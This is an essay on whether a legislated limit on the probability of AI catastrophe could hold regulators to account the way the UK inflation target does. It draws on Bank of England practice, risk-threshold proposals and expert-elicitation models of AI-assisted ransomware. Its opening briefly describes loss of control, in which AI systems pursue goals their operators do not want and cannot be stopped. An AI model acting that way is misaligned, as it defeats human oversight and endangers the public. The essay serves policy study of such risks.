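# Can Catastrophic AI Risk Serve as a Regulatory Target?

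## How an inflation target holds a central bank to account

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. People who worry about catastrophe from such models mostly worry about misuse and loss of control. Misuse could cause mass casualties, for instance if a group built a biological weapon with a model's help. In a loss of control, AI systems would pursue goals that their operators do not want, and nobody could stop them.

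Under some proposals for governing AI, elected politicians would set a catastrophe target, an upper limit on the probability of a defined AI catastrophe over a defined period. A body of experts would then decide what AI developers must do to stay below it. This arrangement is modeled on central banking. In many countries, ministers or legislators set an inflation target, and officials they cannot instruct from day to day decide how to meet it. The United Kingdom has run such a system since 1997 under unusually explicit rules, which makes it a good case for seeing what a target needs in order to work.

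### The British loop

The British target for inflation, the rate at which prices rise, uses the Consumer Prices Index (CPI), which tracks the cost of goods and services that households typically buy. The Bank of England Act 1998 requires the Treasury to specify at least once a year what price stability means. The Chancellor, John Healey, did so in October 2026 in a letter to the Monetary Policy Committee, the nine people at the Bank of England who set interest rates. He kept the target at a 2% rise in the CPI over 12 months, according to ABC Money's *Healey keeps Bank of England's 2% inflation target* (2026). The target applies at all times and is symmetric, so inflation of 1% is as far off as inflation of 3%.

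The Committee then sets Bank Rate, the interest rate that the Bank pays commercial banks on the money they hold with it. When Bank Rate goes up, mortgages and business loans cost more, people spend less, and firms find it harder to raise their prices. Each member has one vote, and the Bank publishes the split. In November 2026, according to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), eight members voted to raise Bank Rate by a quarter of a point to 4%, and the ninth voted for 4.25%.

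The Office for National Statistics, not the Treasury or the Bank, calculates the inflation rate and publishes it every month on dates it announces beforehand. Its *Consumer price inflation, UK* (2026) put CPI inflation at 3.6% in the 12 months to October 2026, up from 3.5% in September. The next figure is due on 16 December.

If the figure lies more than one percentage point from 2% in either direction, the Governor of the Bank must write an open letter to the Chancellor, who replies in public. The page HM Treasury's *HMT open letters* has a list of what the Governor must cover:

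- the outlook for inflation, and why it has moved away from the target
- what the Committee is doing about it
- how long the Committee thinks the return to target should take
- what trade-off it has made between steadier inflation and steadier output
- how all this meets the government's objectives for monetary policy.

If inflation is still more than a percentage point from the target three months later, the Governor writes again. Andrew Bailey, the current Governor, has written many of these letters. He wrote in December 2025 after inflation of 3.2% (Bailey, 2025) and on 30 April 2026 after inflation of 3.3% (Bank of England, 2026). The Chancellor's reply, HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026), is dated the same day. The Governor and the Chancellor exchanged letters again in September.

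The letter carries no penalty because the Bank cannot control everything that moves inflation. Interest rates cannot stop a war from raising the price of gas, and a Committee that tried to hold inflation at exactly 2% through an energy shock would have to cause a recession to push other prices down. The remit therefore lets the Committee bring inflation back to target gradually, and in return the Governor has to explain the delay. ABC Money reports that the Bank interprets its remit as allowing almost complete discretion when inflation is close to target and the shocks are small.

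### A miss in public view

CPI inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022 (HM Treasury, 2024), more than nine percentage points above the target. Energy prices had soared after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the Bank had at first thought the rise in inflation would be temporary. The Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review* attributes this to too much faith in "anchored expectations", the idea that firms and households would keep expecting low inflation whatever the latest figures were.

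Everyone could see that the Bank had missed its target, so the debate was about why. In July 2023 the Court of the Bank, its governing board, asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review how the Bank makes and uses its forecasts. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), made 12 recommendations. One was that staff should be responsible for pointing out significant forecast errors and their sources, especially errors that unforeseen shocks could not explain. The Bank published its first such assessment, the *Forecast Evaluation Report* (Bank of England, 2026), in January 2026.

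Eastern Eye's *Bank of England admits years of 'repeatedly wrong' inflation forecasts* reports that the evaluation found the Bank's inflation forecasts since mid-2021 nearly two percentage points too low, and its wage growth forecasts almost three points too low. Central Banking's *BoE's new forecast evaluation unpacks causes of errors* attributes the errors during the surge to energy prices and world export prices that the forecasters failed to anticipate. After the peak, it says, the forecasts were wrong because they did not fully account for workers and firms responding to high inflation by pushing up wages and prices.

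How much of this was the Bank's fault is debatable. Alan Taylor, a member of the Committee, pointed out in a speech that the Bank's central forecast is a "what-if" exercise, which assumes a particular path for energy prices and can't be expected to hold if prices take another. He also noted in *Central reservations* that, on the evaluation's figures, much of the error at the peak came from energy prices that departed from the assumed path and from other global factors. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) separately tested the Bank's inflation forecasts and found them still accurate relative to common benchmarks, despite the large recent errors. Taylor has an interest in defending the Bank, but the test does not depend on his word, and together they make it plausible that any forecaster would have done badly in 2022. They do less to excuse the Bank's later mistake about wages.

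The loop has not kept inflation at 2%. By September 2026 inflation had exceeded the target in all but three months of the previous five years, according to The Standard's *BoE's Bailey says high energy prices make it harder to leave rates*. The war with Iran has since pushed energy prices up again, and the Bank of England expects inflation of around 5% by the middle of 2027. According to Cyprus Mail's *Bank of England likely to raise interest rates further in 2027* (2026), the Bank's chief economist, Huw Pill, has said of the Committee's response that "we waited too long". The target does not guarantee success, but it has made the failure plain to everyone and obliged the people responsible to explain it in terms that others can check.

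### Steering by a forecast

A change in interest rates is usually estimated to take about two years to have most of its effect on prices. The Committee cannot change today's inflation, which reflects past decisions and unexpected events, so it has to set rates based on what it thinks inflation will be.

The Swedish economist Lars Svensson worked out the logic in *Inflation Forecast Targeting* (1997). In a pared-down form of his model, inflation next year depends on inflation this year and on how hard the economy is running, and the economy next year depends on this year's interest rate:

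π(t+1) = π(t) + a·y(t) + ε(t+1)

y(t+1) = b·y(t) − c·[i(t) − π(t)] + η(t+1)

Here π is inflation, y is the amount by which output exceeds what the economy can sustain, i is the interest rate, and a, b and c are positive constants. The terms ε and η stand for shocks that nobody can foresee. The interest rate of year t affects output in year t+1 and inflation only in year t+2. Putting the second equation into the first gives

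π(t+2) = (1 + ac)·π(t) + a(1 + b)·y(t) − ac·i(t) + [ε(t+1) + a·η(t+1) + ε(t+2)]

Everything before the square bracket is the forecast that the bank can make in year t. The bracket holds the shocks of the next two years. The bank can do no better than choose i(t) so that the forecast equals the target, and with a target of 2% that means

i(t) = π(t) + [π(t) − 2]/(ac) + y(t)·(1 + b)/c

A bank that follows this rule with the right constants will still miss the target nearly every year, by exactly the amount in the bracket. Svensson concluded that the bank should use its inflation forecast as the intermediate target and publish it, so that outsiders can see whether the bank is aiming for the right inflation rate. This makes the forecast an operational target, which officials can use to guide their decisions and outsiders can use to judge them.

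Central banks also steer by a quantity that nobody can observe, since expected inflation in 2028 is as unobservable today as the probability of a disaster. But when 2028 arrives, statisticians will publish actual inflation in the same units as the forecast. Sometimes the official figure comes within weeks. Daily Sabah's *UK inflation hits 1-year high but markets trim rate hike bets* reports that in early November 2026 the Bank forecast inflation of 3.7% for October, and that the official figure two weeks later was 3.6%.

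One such comparison proves little, because a miss can reflect bad luck, bad modelling or both. In Svensson's terms, an observer who sees inflation at 4% cannot tell whether the shocks in the bracket were large or the bank had a, b or c wrong. Many comparisons help, since shocks should fall on both sides of the forecast over time, while a faulty model tends to err in the same direction. The Bank has published forecasts every quarter since the Committee was formed, more than a hundred in all. They provide less evidence than that number suggests, because two-year forecasts made a few months apart overlap and one large shock throws off several at once. The Bank's staff still have enough of them to say that recent errors were mostly in one direction and to look for a cause.

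### Why Tucker wants an objective that outsiders can monitor

Following Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer, economists distinguish between goal independence, a central bank's freedom to choose its goals, and instrument independence, its freedom to choose how to meet them. The Bank of England has only instrument independence. Its Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates to meet the 2% inflation target that the Chancellor chooses.

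Paul Tucker, a deputy governor of the Bank until 2013, has since asked when a democracy may hand power in this way to officials whom voters cannot remove. In *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2018) argues that the legislature should first set a clear objective that others can monitor, and only after public debate. His full criteria, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints, also require that society's preferences be reasonably stable, that people have good grounds to expect the instruments to work, and that experts outside the agency be able to judge its performance. The agency should not have to make big choices about who gains and who loses, or about society's values.

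Tucker justifies delegation on the ground that politicians find it hard to keep certain promises. He thinks expertise alone is not enough, because a panel of experts could advise in public and leave the decision to a minister. He told a House of Lords committee in 2022 that Margaret Thatcher was sincere about low inflation but could never bring herself to stick to an objective for it (transcript in Industry and Regulators Committee, *Parliamentary scrutiny of regulators*, 2022). Officials who don't face elections can keep the promise, but they need a reason to. Tucker suggests professional reputation, which motivates officials only if other people can tell whether they have delivered. If the objective is too vague for that, insulation from politics protects the officials without benefiting the public.

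Vague objectives also leave value judgements to unelected officials. Tucker gave the Lords the example of the Financial Conduct Authority, whose duties included securing "an appropriate degree of protection for consumers". How much protection is appropriate depends partly on one's politics. An agency with several such duties must choose between them, and after each failure its critics can decide with hindsight which one should have come first. Tucker was explicit that elected politicians should have the final say on how much risk a society should take.

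With a 2% target to compare with the latest inflation data, members of a parliamentary committee can ask the Governor a short question that the public understands, and journalists notice if they don't ask it. In May 2022, with inflation far above target, Tucker said the monetary regime was "going rather well" because people were asking why inflation was so high. He distinguishes this scrutiny of how officials have used their powers from scrutiny of whether Parliament designed the right regime. When the MP George Mudie complained that hearings made no difference to what the Bank did, Tucker and the then Governor, Mervyn King, answered that the law left interest rate decisions to them and that Parliament could change the law.

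He opposes independence for agencies without such an objective: "To the extent that you cannot define it, I am not for their independence." He would rather have worse policy from politicians than somewhat better policy from officials whom Parliament cannot oversee. Many people would find that too strict, as he acknowledged, and an emergency might well strain it. But it is a serious standard, and even central banks do not always meet it. Many of them also supervise commercial banks, to prevent crises that come perhaps once in a generation. Supervisors keep what they know about each bank confidential, so nobody outside can judge their work until a bank has failed. Tucker therefore calls this a "trust us" regime. Money and Banking makes a similar complaint about the Federal Reserve, whose mandate for financial resilience has no numerical target. Tucker has suggested one, a limit on how often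 society should expect a crisis like that of 2008 over a given period.

### What the loop depends on

Inflation targeting copes with an unobservable forecast, large errors and five years of missed targets because of several features of inflation and the rules around it. These features are easy to overlook because they all occur together in central banking.

The Office for National Statistics measures inflation independently of the Bank of England and the Chancellor, so officials who miss the target can't improve their record by judging their own performance more leniently.

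A new inflation figure comes out every month and a new forecast every quarter. This repetition allowed the Bank's staff to find a pattern in the forecast errors after 2021. A single bad forecast would not have been enough to show one.

The errors have also been survivable. Inflation of 11.1% harmed British households, but the country could still commission a review, change the forecasting and argue about the next rate rise. Tucker counts "policy via trial and error" among the values of a democracy, and a society can make policy that way only if it survives its errors.

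The Bank also knows how Bank Rate affects inflation. That knowledge is rough, as the mistake about wages showed, and the Bank cannot do much about the price of gas. But when the Committee sees inflation heading for 5%, it knows which way to move Bank Rate and roughly how long the change will take to work, and most economists outside the Bank would agree on both.

Last, there is an agreed rule for when the bank misses its target. The remit set the one-point margin before anyone knew what inflation would do, and a figure of 3.2% obliges the Governor to write a letter explaining the miss, whoever is to blame. People still disagree about the blame, but the rule settles whether the miss needs explaining.

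A catastrophe target would copy the outward form of this arrangement, with politicians setting a number and experts choosing the instruments. Whether it could hold anybody to account depends on which of these five properties the probability of a catastrophe has: an independent measure, repetition, survivable errors, a known link from instrument to outcome, and an agreed rule for what happens after a miss.

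## Stating a limit on catastrophic AI risk

The British inflation target fits into one sentence because statisticians have settled the definitions behind it. The 2% refers to a published index, for one country, over 12 months. A catastrophe target has no such index, and the choice of definitions can matter more than the number. If a parliament resolved to keep the probability of an AI catastrophe below 1 in 10,000, officials could not act on that until somebody had decided how bad an event must be to count, how long a period the probability covers, which AI systems it covers, and whether it includes disasters that could have happened without AI.

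### How bad an event has to be

Legislators and AI companies have drawn this line in different places. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish frameworks describing how they manage catastrophic risk. New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and the governor later negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Companies include their own definitions in their frameworks, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes those of OpenAI and xAI.

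| Document | People harmed | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident | more than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act (New York), as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries | at least $1 billion |
| xAI's framework | more than 100 deaths | more than $1 billion |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | thousands of deaths or grave injuries | hundreds of billions of dollars |

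A biological attack that killed 500 people would cross the first three lines. It would not cross OpenAI's unless it also did enormous economic damage.

None of the four definitions includes a probability. SB 53 refers to a "foreseeable and material" risk, and the bill that New York's legislature passed would have stopped developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk". Lawyers can argue about what these terms mean, but without numbers nobody can add up the risk across 40 models.

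A probability without a severity cut-off is just as incomplete. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on an event that kills 50 people allows an average of one death every 200 years, which is stricter than almost any other limit governments set. The same limit on an event that kills all eight billion people alive allows an average of 800,000 deaths a year, and that figure leaves out everyone who would have lived later. Regulators can instead set several limits, with lower permitted probabilities for greater harms. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reviewed practice in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries and found that regulators who limit deaths mostly do it this way.

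### The period and the unit

Small annual probabilities add up. If the probability of a catastrophe is p in every year, and one year's luck does not affect the next, the probability of at least one catastrophe in T years is

1 − (1 − p)^T

An annual risk of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 0.3% over 30 years, 1 in 1,000 to about 3%, and 1% to about 26%. A minister could defend 1% a year as a small number, even though it means about a one in four chance of catastrophe over a 30-year mortgage.

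Short periods are easier to assess, but they miss slow harms. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit companies' planning cycles, and point out that a group using an AI model to develop a biological weapon might need several years. A limit on harm within a year of release would leave out that attack. The target therefore has to specify whether harm counts toward the year it happens or the year the developer released the model.

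The limit also needs a unit. Aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year, so the total risk they permit rises when airlines fly more or utilities build more reactors. If a government set its AI limit per model, the total permitted risk would also rise with every release. A limit per developer would be little better, since new companies can enter. Only a worldwide limit caps the public's total exposure, but it does not specify what any particular developer must do.

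The geographic scope of a limit is simpler. The US nuclear regulator's limits on deaths around a plant cover people living within one mile for individual risk and within 50 miles for risk to the population. Koessler and colleagues think an AI limit may have to cover harm anywhere, because companies sell access to their models worldwide and a cyberattack can reach any connected system.

### Total risk or added risk

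Terrorists were trying to make biological weapons before chatbots existed, so a limit on AI risk could refer either to the total probability of a biological catastrophe or only to the part that AI adds, known as marginal risk. Koessler and colleagues prefer marginal risk for dangers that already exist, while total risk makes sense for dangers that only AI creates, such as a loss of control. They would express marginal risk in percentage points rather than as a proportional increase, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

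Marginal risk requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline can make the limit ineffective. Suppose each new model adds 0.05 percentage points to the annual probability of a catastrophic cyberattack, and the limit is 0.1 points per model. If every developer compares its model with a world that already contains all the earlier ones, every model passes, even though 40 models together raise the probability by two percentage points. Developers might also include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline. Koessler and colleagues warn that each could then behave recklessly on the ground that the others will.

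Some company policies already work like this. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3 of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify releasing a model by comparing its added risk with that of competitors' models. Meta's limit applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. In its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had already released something as dangerous without them. These clauses make sense for a company judging its own effect, since holding back does little good if a rival offers the same capability. But a government that cares about total risk would need a fixed baseline, such as the level of risk before any frontier model was on the market.

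Stating a limit also requires deciding which harms count as caused by AI. The usual legal test is whether the harm would have happened without the model. Used alone, that test includes far too many harms, because a general-purpose technology contributes a little to a huge number of events. As an example, Koessler and colleagues suggest a limit that covers only the direct effects of developing, releasing or using a model. It would include an attack by a malicious user but exclude harm to workers whose jobs AI replaces.

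### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Even a well-defined limit is hard to use if nobody can tell how much risk a model poses. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues distinguish two kinds of limit. A risk threshold limits the likelihood of a given harm, for instance by requiring that a model not raise the chance of a certain amount of criminal damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. Under a capability threshold, a developer must add safeguards once its model can do a specified thing, such as guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen.

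The risk threshold concerns the harm people care about, but checking it requires an estimate of risk, and such estimates are considered highly unreliable at present. Developers can test capabilities much more easily, but the same capability can be more or less dangerous depending on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared.

A regulator or company can use a risk threshold in two ways. The direct way, common in other industries, is for the company to estimate an activity's risk and compare it with the limit. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safety measures and estimates again, and it goes ahead only when the estimate is low enough.

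The indirect way uses the risk threshold to set the capability thresholds. First, someone sets the tolerated level of risk. Then analysts build a risk model, a step-by-step account of how harm could occur, with a probability for each step. Finally, they set the capability threshold at the level of capability where the risk would exceed the limit unless the developer added safeguards.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the limit on added risk from biological attacks is 1 in 10,000 a year, and analysts expect ten groups a year to attempt one. A model that could coach a novice would raise each group's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. Across ten groups, that adds a risk of about 2 in 1,000 a year, 20 times the limit. "Can coach a novice" therefore becomes a capability threshold, and a developer whose model reaches it needs safeguards that remove at least 95% of the added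 risk. The developer can then test for the capability and the strength of the safeguards without estimating the risk again for each release. The result is only as reliable as the guesses about the number of groups and their chances of success. The next section covers how experts make such guesses.

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for having risk thresholds. A company that sets its limit beforehand can less easily decide afterward that whatever risk it found was acceptable. Regulators can apply the same limit to biological and cyber risks, whereas capability thresholds chosen separately might allow much more risk in one area than in the other. A limit on risk also leaves companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards.

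They also identify four difficulties. The main one is that data on past incidents is scarce, so estimates rest mostly on modeling and expert judgment. The second is that AI is a general-purpose technology with more uses than anyone can foresee, which they think a regulator can handle by specifying which effects are in scope. The third is that a company facing a limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Regulators could check the estimates, or make companies break a risk into steps and have a different assessor estimate each one, so that no single assessor controls the final number. The last difficulty is ethical, since somebody has to choose how much risk to accept in return for AI's benefits. They reply that companies already make this choice implicitly whenever they release a model.

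Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. For now, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. A company might estimate that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk and still leave it unchanged, either because the capability is very useful or because the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. Koessler and colleagues expect to rely more on risk thresholds if the estimates improve.

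This advice is sensible for a company but a serious limitation for a catastrophe target. A limit that may be set aside whenever the risk estimate looks doubtful will not bind anyone, because the estimates nearly always look doubtful. Koessler and colleagues offer a middle course, in which a company that crosses a risk threshold must notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to stop the release. The Governor's open letter has a similar trigger, but an independent office publishes the figure that sets it off, whereas here the company itself would often produce the estimate.

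### Who should choose the number

Koessler and colleagues want regulators to explore risk thresholds because they consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set them. A company that releases a model collects the revenue, but most of the people a disaster would hurt are neither its customers nor its shareholders, so it will tend to accept more risk than they would. Regulators have better incentives and act on the public's behalf. Until regulators set thresholds, Koessler and colleagues think companies should at least set their own, since having none would be worse.

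The comparison between regulators and companies does not settle whether elected politicians or the regulator's officials should choose the tolerated level of risk. Under Tucker's criteria from the previous section, politicians would make that choice, because it is a value judgement.

Experts on AI policy seem to want a broader group to set thresholds. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 people in September and October 2024. The invitees included 268 members of the network of AI experts run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, and 111 AI researchers from outside the network. Of the 166 who took part, 126 to 128 answered each question about who should set thresholds. They rated each option from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

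| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Participants strongly rejected letting companies set thresholds alone, which is striking because roughly a fifth of those who stated their sector worked in private business. The support for panels is harder to interpret. Governments would sit on these panels, so a participant could favor one and still think that ministers should make the final decision. Academics, officials and civil society groups, who made up most of the sample, would also gain seats. The question also covered thresholds of every kind, including limits on the computing power used to train models. Someone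 might reasonably want a panel to set a technical threshold and a parliamentary vote to set a catastrophe target.

Survey participants mostly rejected a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67) and favored different thresholds for different harms (1.22). They were evenly balanced on whether crossing a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule such as a ban on release (0.00). They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the survey did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea. Schuett also co-wrote *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which several participants in a separate public consultation recommended, so the survey and that paper are not independent evidence that risk thresholds make sense.

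### What companies have written down

No company has yet published the kind of limit that a catastrophe target would need. Stelling and colleagues evaluated the frameworks of 12 companies for the research organization SaferAI, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

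One criterion was whether the company states its risk tolerance as a numerical severity and probability for every risk it covers. All 12 companies scored 0%. Under a weaker criterion, a company could describe the scenario in words if it gave a probability for it. OpenAI, Meta and the coding company Magic scored 10% on this, and the rest scored 0%. Meta's 10% was based only on its stated hope that its framework would encourage research on quantifying risks. Scores were higher for describing an unacceptable outcome in words, reaching 75% for Meta, which lists the catastrophes it wants to prevent in each area.

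Scores like these involve judgement, and another assessor might well have given Meta 0% or 25%. It is much easier to check whether a document contains a probability. The scores cover published frameworks and not what companies do internally, so a company could have a number that it doesn't publish, though that would not help the public. Stelling and colleagues also scored a version of Anthropic's policy that is now out of date.

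The strictest criterion also has a weakness, because it describes risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. That product is the same for a certain loss of 100 lives and a 1 in 10 million chance of losing a billion, which most people would not treat as equal. Stelling and colleagues' example of a good tolerance, less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage, states severity and probability separately, which is better for a catastrophe target.

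### Dividing the allowance

Suppose politicians have made all these choices and set a world limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. Developers release 40 new frontier models that year, and a regulator gives each an equal share:

1/10,000 ÷ 40 = 2.5 in a million

Adding up the shares won't understate the risk just because models fail for related reasons, since the probability that at least one model causes a catastrophe can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities. If all 40 had the same flaw, the true risk would be lower than the sum. But the sum can be too low if a disaster needs two models and the regulator attributes it to neither, for instance when one model finds a security hole and another exploits it.

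A limit of 2.5 in a million is also too generous because it ignores models already in use. If each model stays in service for three years and developers keep releasing 40 a year, 120 will be in use at any time, and each can carry a risk of only about 0.8 in a million. Models that anyone can download may never go out of service.

The US Federal Aviation Administration has already had to divide an allowance of this sort. It used to set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 it replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but a rocket with a risk of 40 in a million from debris and very little from the other two would fail under the old rule and pass under the new one. An AI regulator would face the same choice between separate limits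 for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, which are easier to check, and a single limit that lets each developer trade one risk against another.

Splitting a launch limit among dangers raises no question of fairness, since one operator is responsible for all of them, but a worldwide limit on AI risk would have to be split among competing companies. Equal shares per model would reward a developer for releasing ten narrow models instead of one general one, and equal shares per company would reward it for setting up subsidiaries. The regulator could auction shares, as governments do with pollution permits, but a model's risk, unlike a power station's emissions, can't be measured. It could also give larger shares to models with greater benefits, but it would then have to decide whether a model for drug discovery should be allowed more risk than one that writes software.

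These are choices about who gains and who loses, and Tucker would not leave them to unelected officials. Politicians would need to set both the limit and the principle for dividing the allowance, and the regulator would then apply that principle.

If a new developer introduces a 41st model, the regulator can cut each model's share from 2.5 to about 2.4 in a million, which means requiring stronger safeguards on models that companies have already sold. It can refuse the new model, which protects the incumbents from competition. Or it can hold part of the allowance in reserve from the start. With a tenth in reserve, the 40 models would get 2.25 in a million each, and four more could be added at the same level before the regulator had to cut shares or refuse a model.

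All of this assumes an authority with power over every developer. National governments do not have that power. If three of them each allowed their own companies a total risk of 1 in 10,000, the world would face a risk of up to 3 in 10,000. If a developer in a country outside the arrangement then released its own model, the participating governments would have to tighten the limit for the companies that obey it or accept that the world limit no longer holds.

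## Estimating the probability of an event that has not happened

A regulator enforcing a probability limit of 1 in 10,000 needs an estimate to compare with it. Car insurers can calculate theirs from past claims, but no AI catastrophe has happened. Analysts can break the path to a catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each, or they can ask well-informed people for the overall probability. Both approaches depend on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting and combining experts' probability judgements. The US nuclear regulator uses it to estimate the risks of power plants, according to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an early attempt to do something similar for AI.

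### A ransomware gang in numbers

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method with six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios that represent the danger.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage of an attack, and the damage a successful attack does.
3. Estimate all these numbers for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help.
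4. Choose something measurable that indicates what an AI system can do, such as its score on a standard test.
5. Ask experts how the numbers from step 3 would change if attackers had an AI with a given score.
6. Combine the answers by simulation into an estimate of the total risk.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried this first on cybercrime, where there is at least some data. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* covers nine kinds of attack, including ransomware against smaller firms. In the ransomware scenario, a gang of about ten people breaks into a company with revenue of $10 million to $50 million through a flaw in an internet-facing system. They copy the company's files, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom of around $100,000.

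To estimate the number of such gangs, the team started from an assumed 700 groups that rent ransomware from larger criminal operations. They took roughly a third to be the right size and rounded to 200. They assumed that 40% of those gangs attack firms of this size, leaving 80, and that 40% of the 80 both steal and encrypt files, leaving 32. About 29% of ransomware attacks begin with a software flaw, which reduced the estimate to about ten gangs. Sources disagreed so much about how many gangs both steal and encrypt files that the team chose the most directly usable figure. More cautious guesses at each stage would give one gang, and bolder guesses would give 40.

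They estimated that each gang makes 200 attempts a year, with a plausible range of 75 to 500, so ten gangs make about 2,000. If the low guesses for both the number of gangs and the attempts per gang are right, there are only 75 attempts a year, and if both high guesses are right, there are 20,000. The range is more than 250-fold even before estimating the chance of success, although police forces and security companies publish statistics in this field every year.

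For the chance of success, the team uses a public catalog of attackers' methods, MITRE ATT&CK, which divides attacks into 14 tactics such as getting in, moving through the network and removing data. An attack succeeds only if every tactic that the scenario requires succeeds, so the probabilities multiply:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step n, given step n − 1)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has six steps and each works 60% of the time. The whole attack then works 4.7% of the time, so if ten gangs make 2,000 attempts a year, about 93 succeed. At $500,000 of damage each, that comes to $47 million a year. Now suppose AI raises the chance at each step to 70% and makes the crime easy enough that there are 15 gangs, making 3,000 attempts. The attack now works 11.8% of the time, and about 353 successes cause $176 million of damage. Fairly modest help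 at each step, together with the extra gangs, has nearly quadrupled the damage.

The team asked 43 cybersecurity specialists to estimate the size of that help, and nine agreed. They based their estimates on two benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. For each task, the experts considered an AI able to solve everything up to that level and estimated quantities such as how many gangs there would be and how often each step would succeed. A full set came to 50 estimates per person. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again.

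In the last step a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times. The results reflect both the experts' own doubts and the disagreement between them. They also show why a mean can differ a lot from a best guess. For quantities with no natural ceiling, the team uses a curve whose mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6

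where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. With 1, 10 and 40 gangs, the mean is 13.5, though the best guess is still ten. Multiplying several lopsided factors like this stretches the high end further.

### What the nine scenarios produced

Murray and colleagues found that the best AI available in October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. An AI able to do every task in both benchmarks would raise it further. The cause of the increase varied by scenario, with more attackers in one and better odds of success or larger damages in another.

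The human experts estimated only the scenario of ransomware attacks on smaller firms. For the other eight scenarios, the team asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five kinds of cybersecurity expert. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' figures for chances of success were on average within 6% of the humans', but their figures for quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. In the totals, the humans' estimate of the increase due to AI was in some places more than ten times that of the simulated experts.

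Some of the results look like side effects of the method. Estimated damage fell in two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts' stated reason was that current AI tools can hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. The human experts made mistakes too. One gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

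Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, for reasons that also apply to a catastrophe target. The method estimates expected annual loss, which, like a risk tolerance stated as severity multiplied by probability, can be the same for one unlikely catastrophe and many ordinary attacks. They acknowledge that experts find it hard to account for rare, enormous losses when estimating an average. They also acknowledge that decision-makers might prefer the probability that harm exceeds a given amount, which is the estimate a catastrophe target requires.

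Multiplying a baseline rate doesn't work for new kinds of attack. If no amateur has ever sabotaged a uranium-processing plant, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it still gives zero, however many people will try once AI can help. The estimates also leave out new defenses and assume that attackers can get around a model's safeguards, both of which would make the estimates too high. Nobody knows whether these errors cancel out.

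Still, a published calculation lets critics find the number they disagree with. Someone who thinks there are 50 gangs can change that number and recalculate the risk, which isn't possible with a statement that the risk is "significant". In ordinary cybercrime, analysts can also check estimates against what happens. Murray and colleagues note that if a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and none appeared, analysts could look for the mistake.

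### Networks and bands

A regulator enforcing a limit on ransomware risk needs to know whether the risk is above or below that limit, not the expected cost of ransomware. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman, Newman and colleagues, 2026) recommends using a Bayesian network to answer that question. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each factor, such as an AI's skill at finding software flaws or the quality of a target's defenses, has a probability that depends on the factors leading into it. When new evidence changes the probability of one factor, the probabilities of the rest are updated to match.

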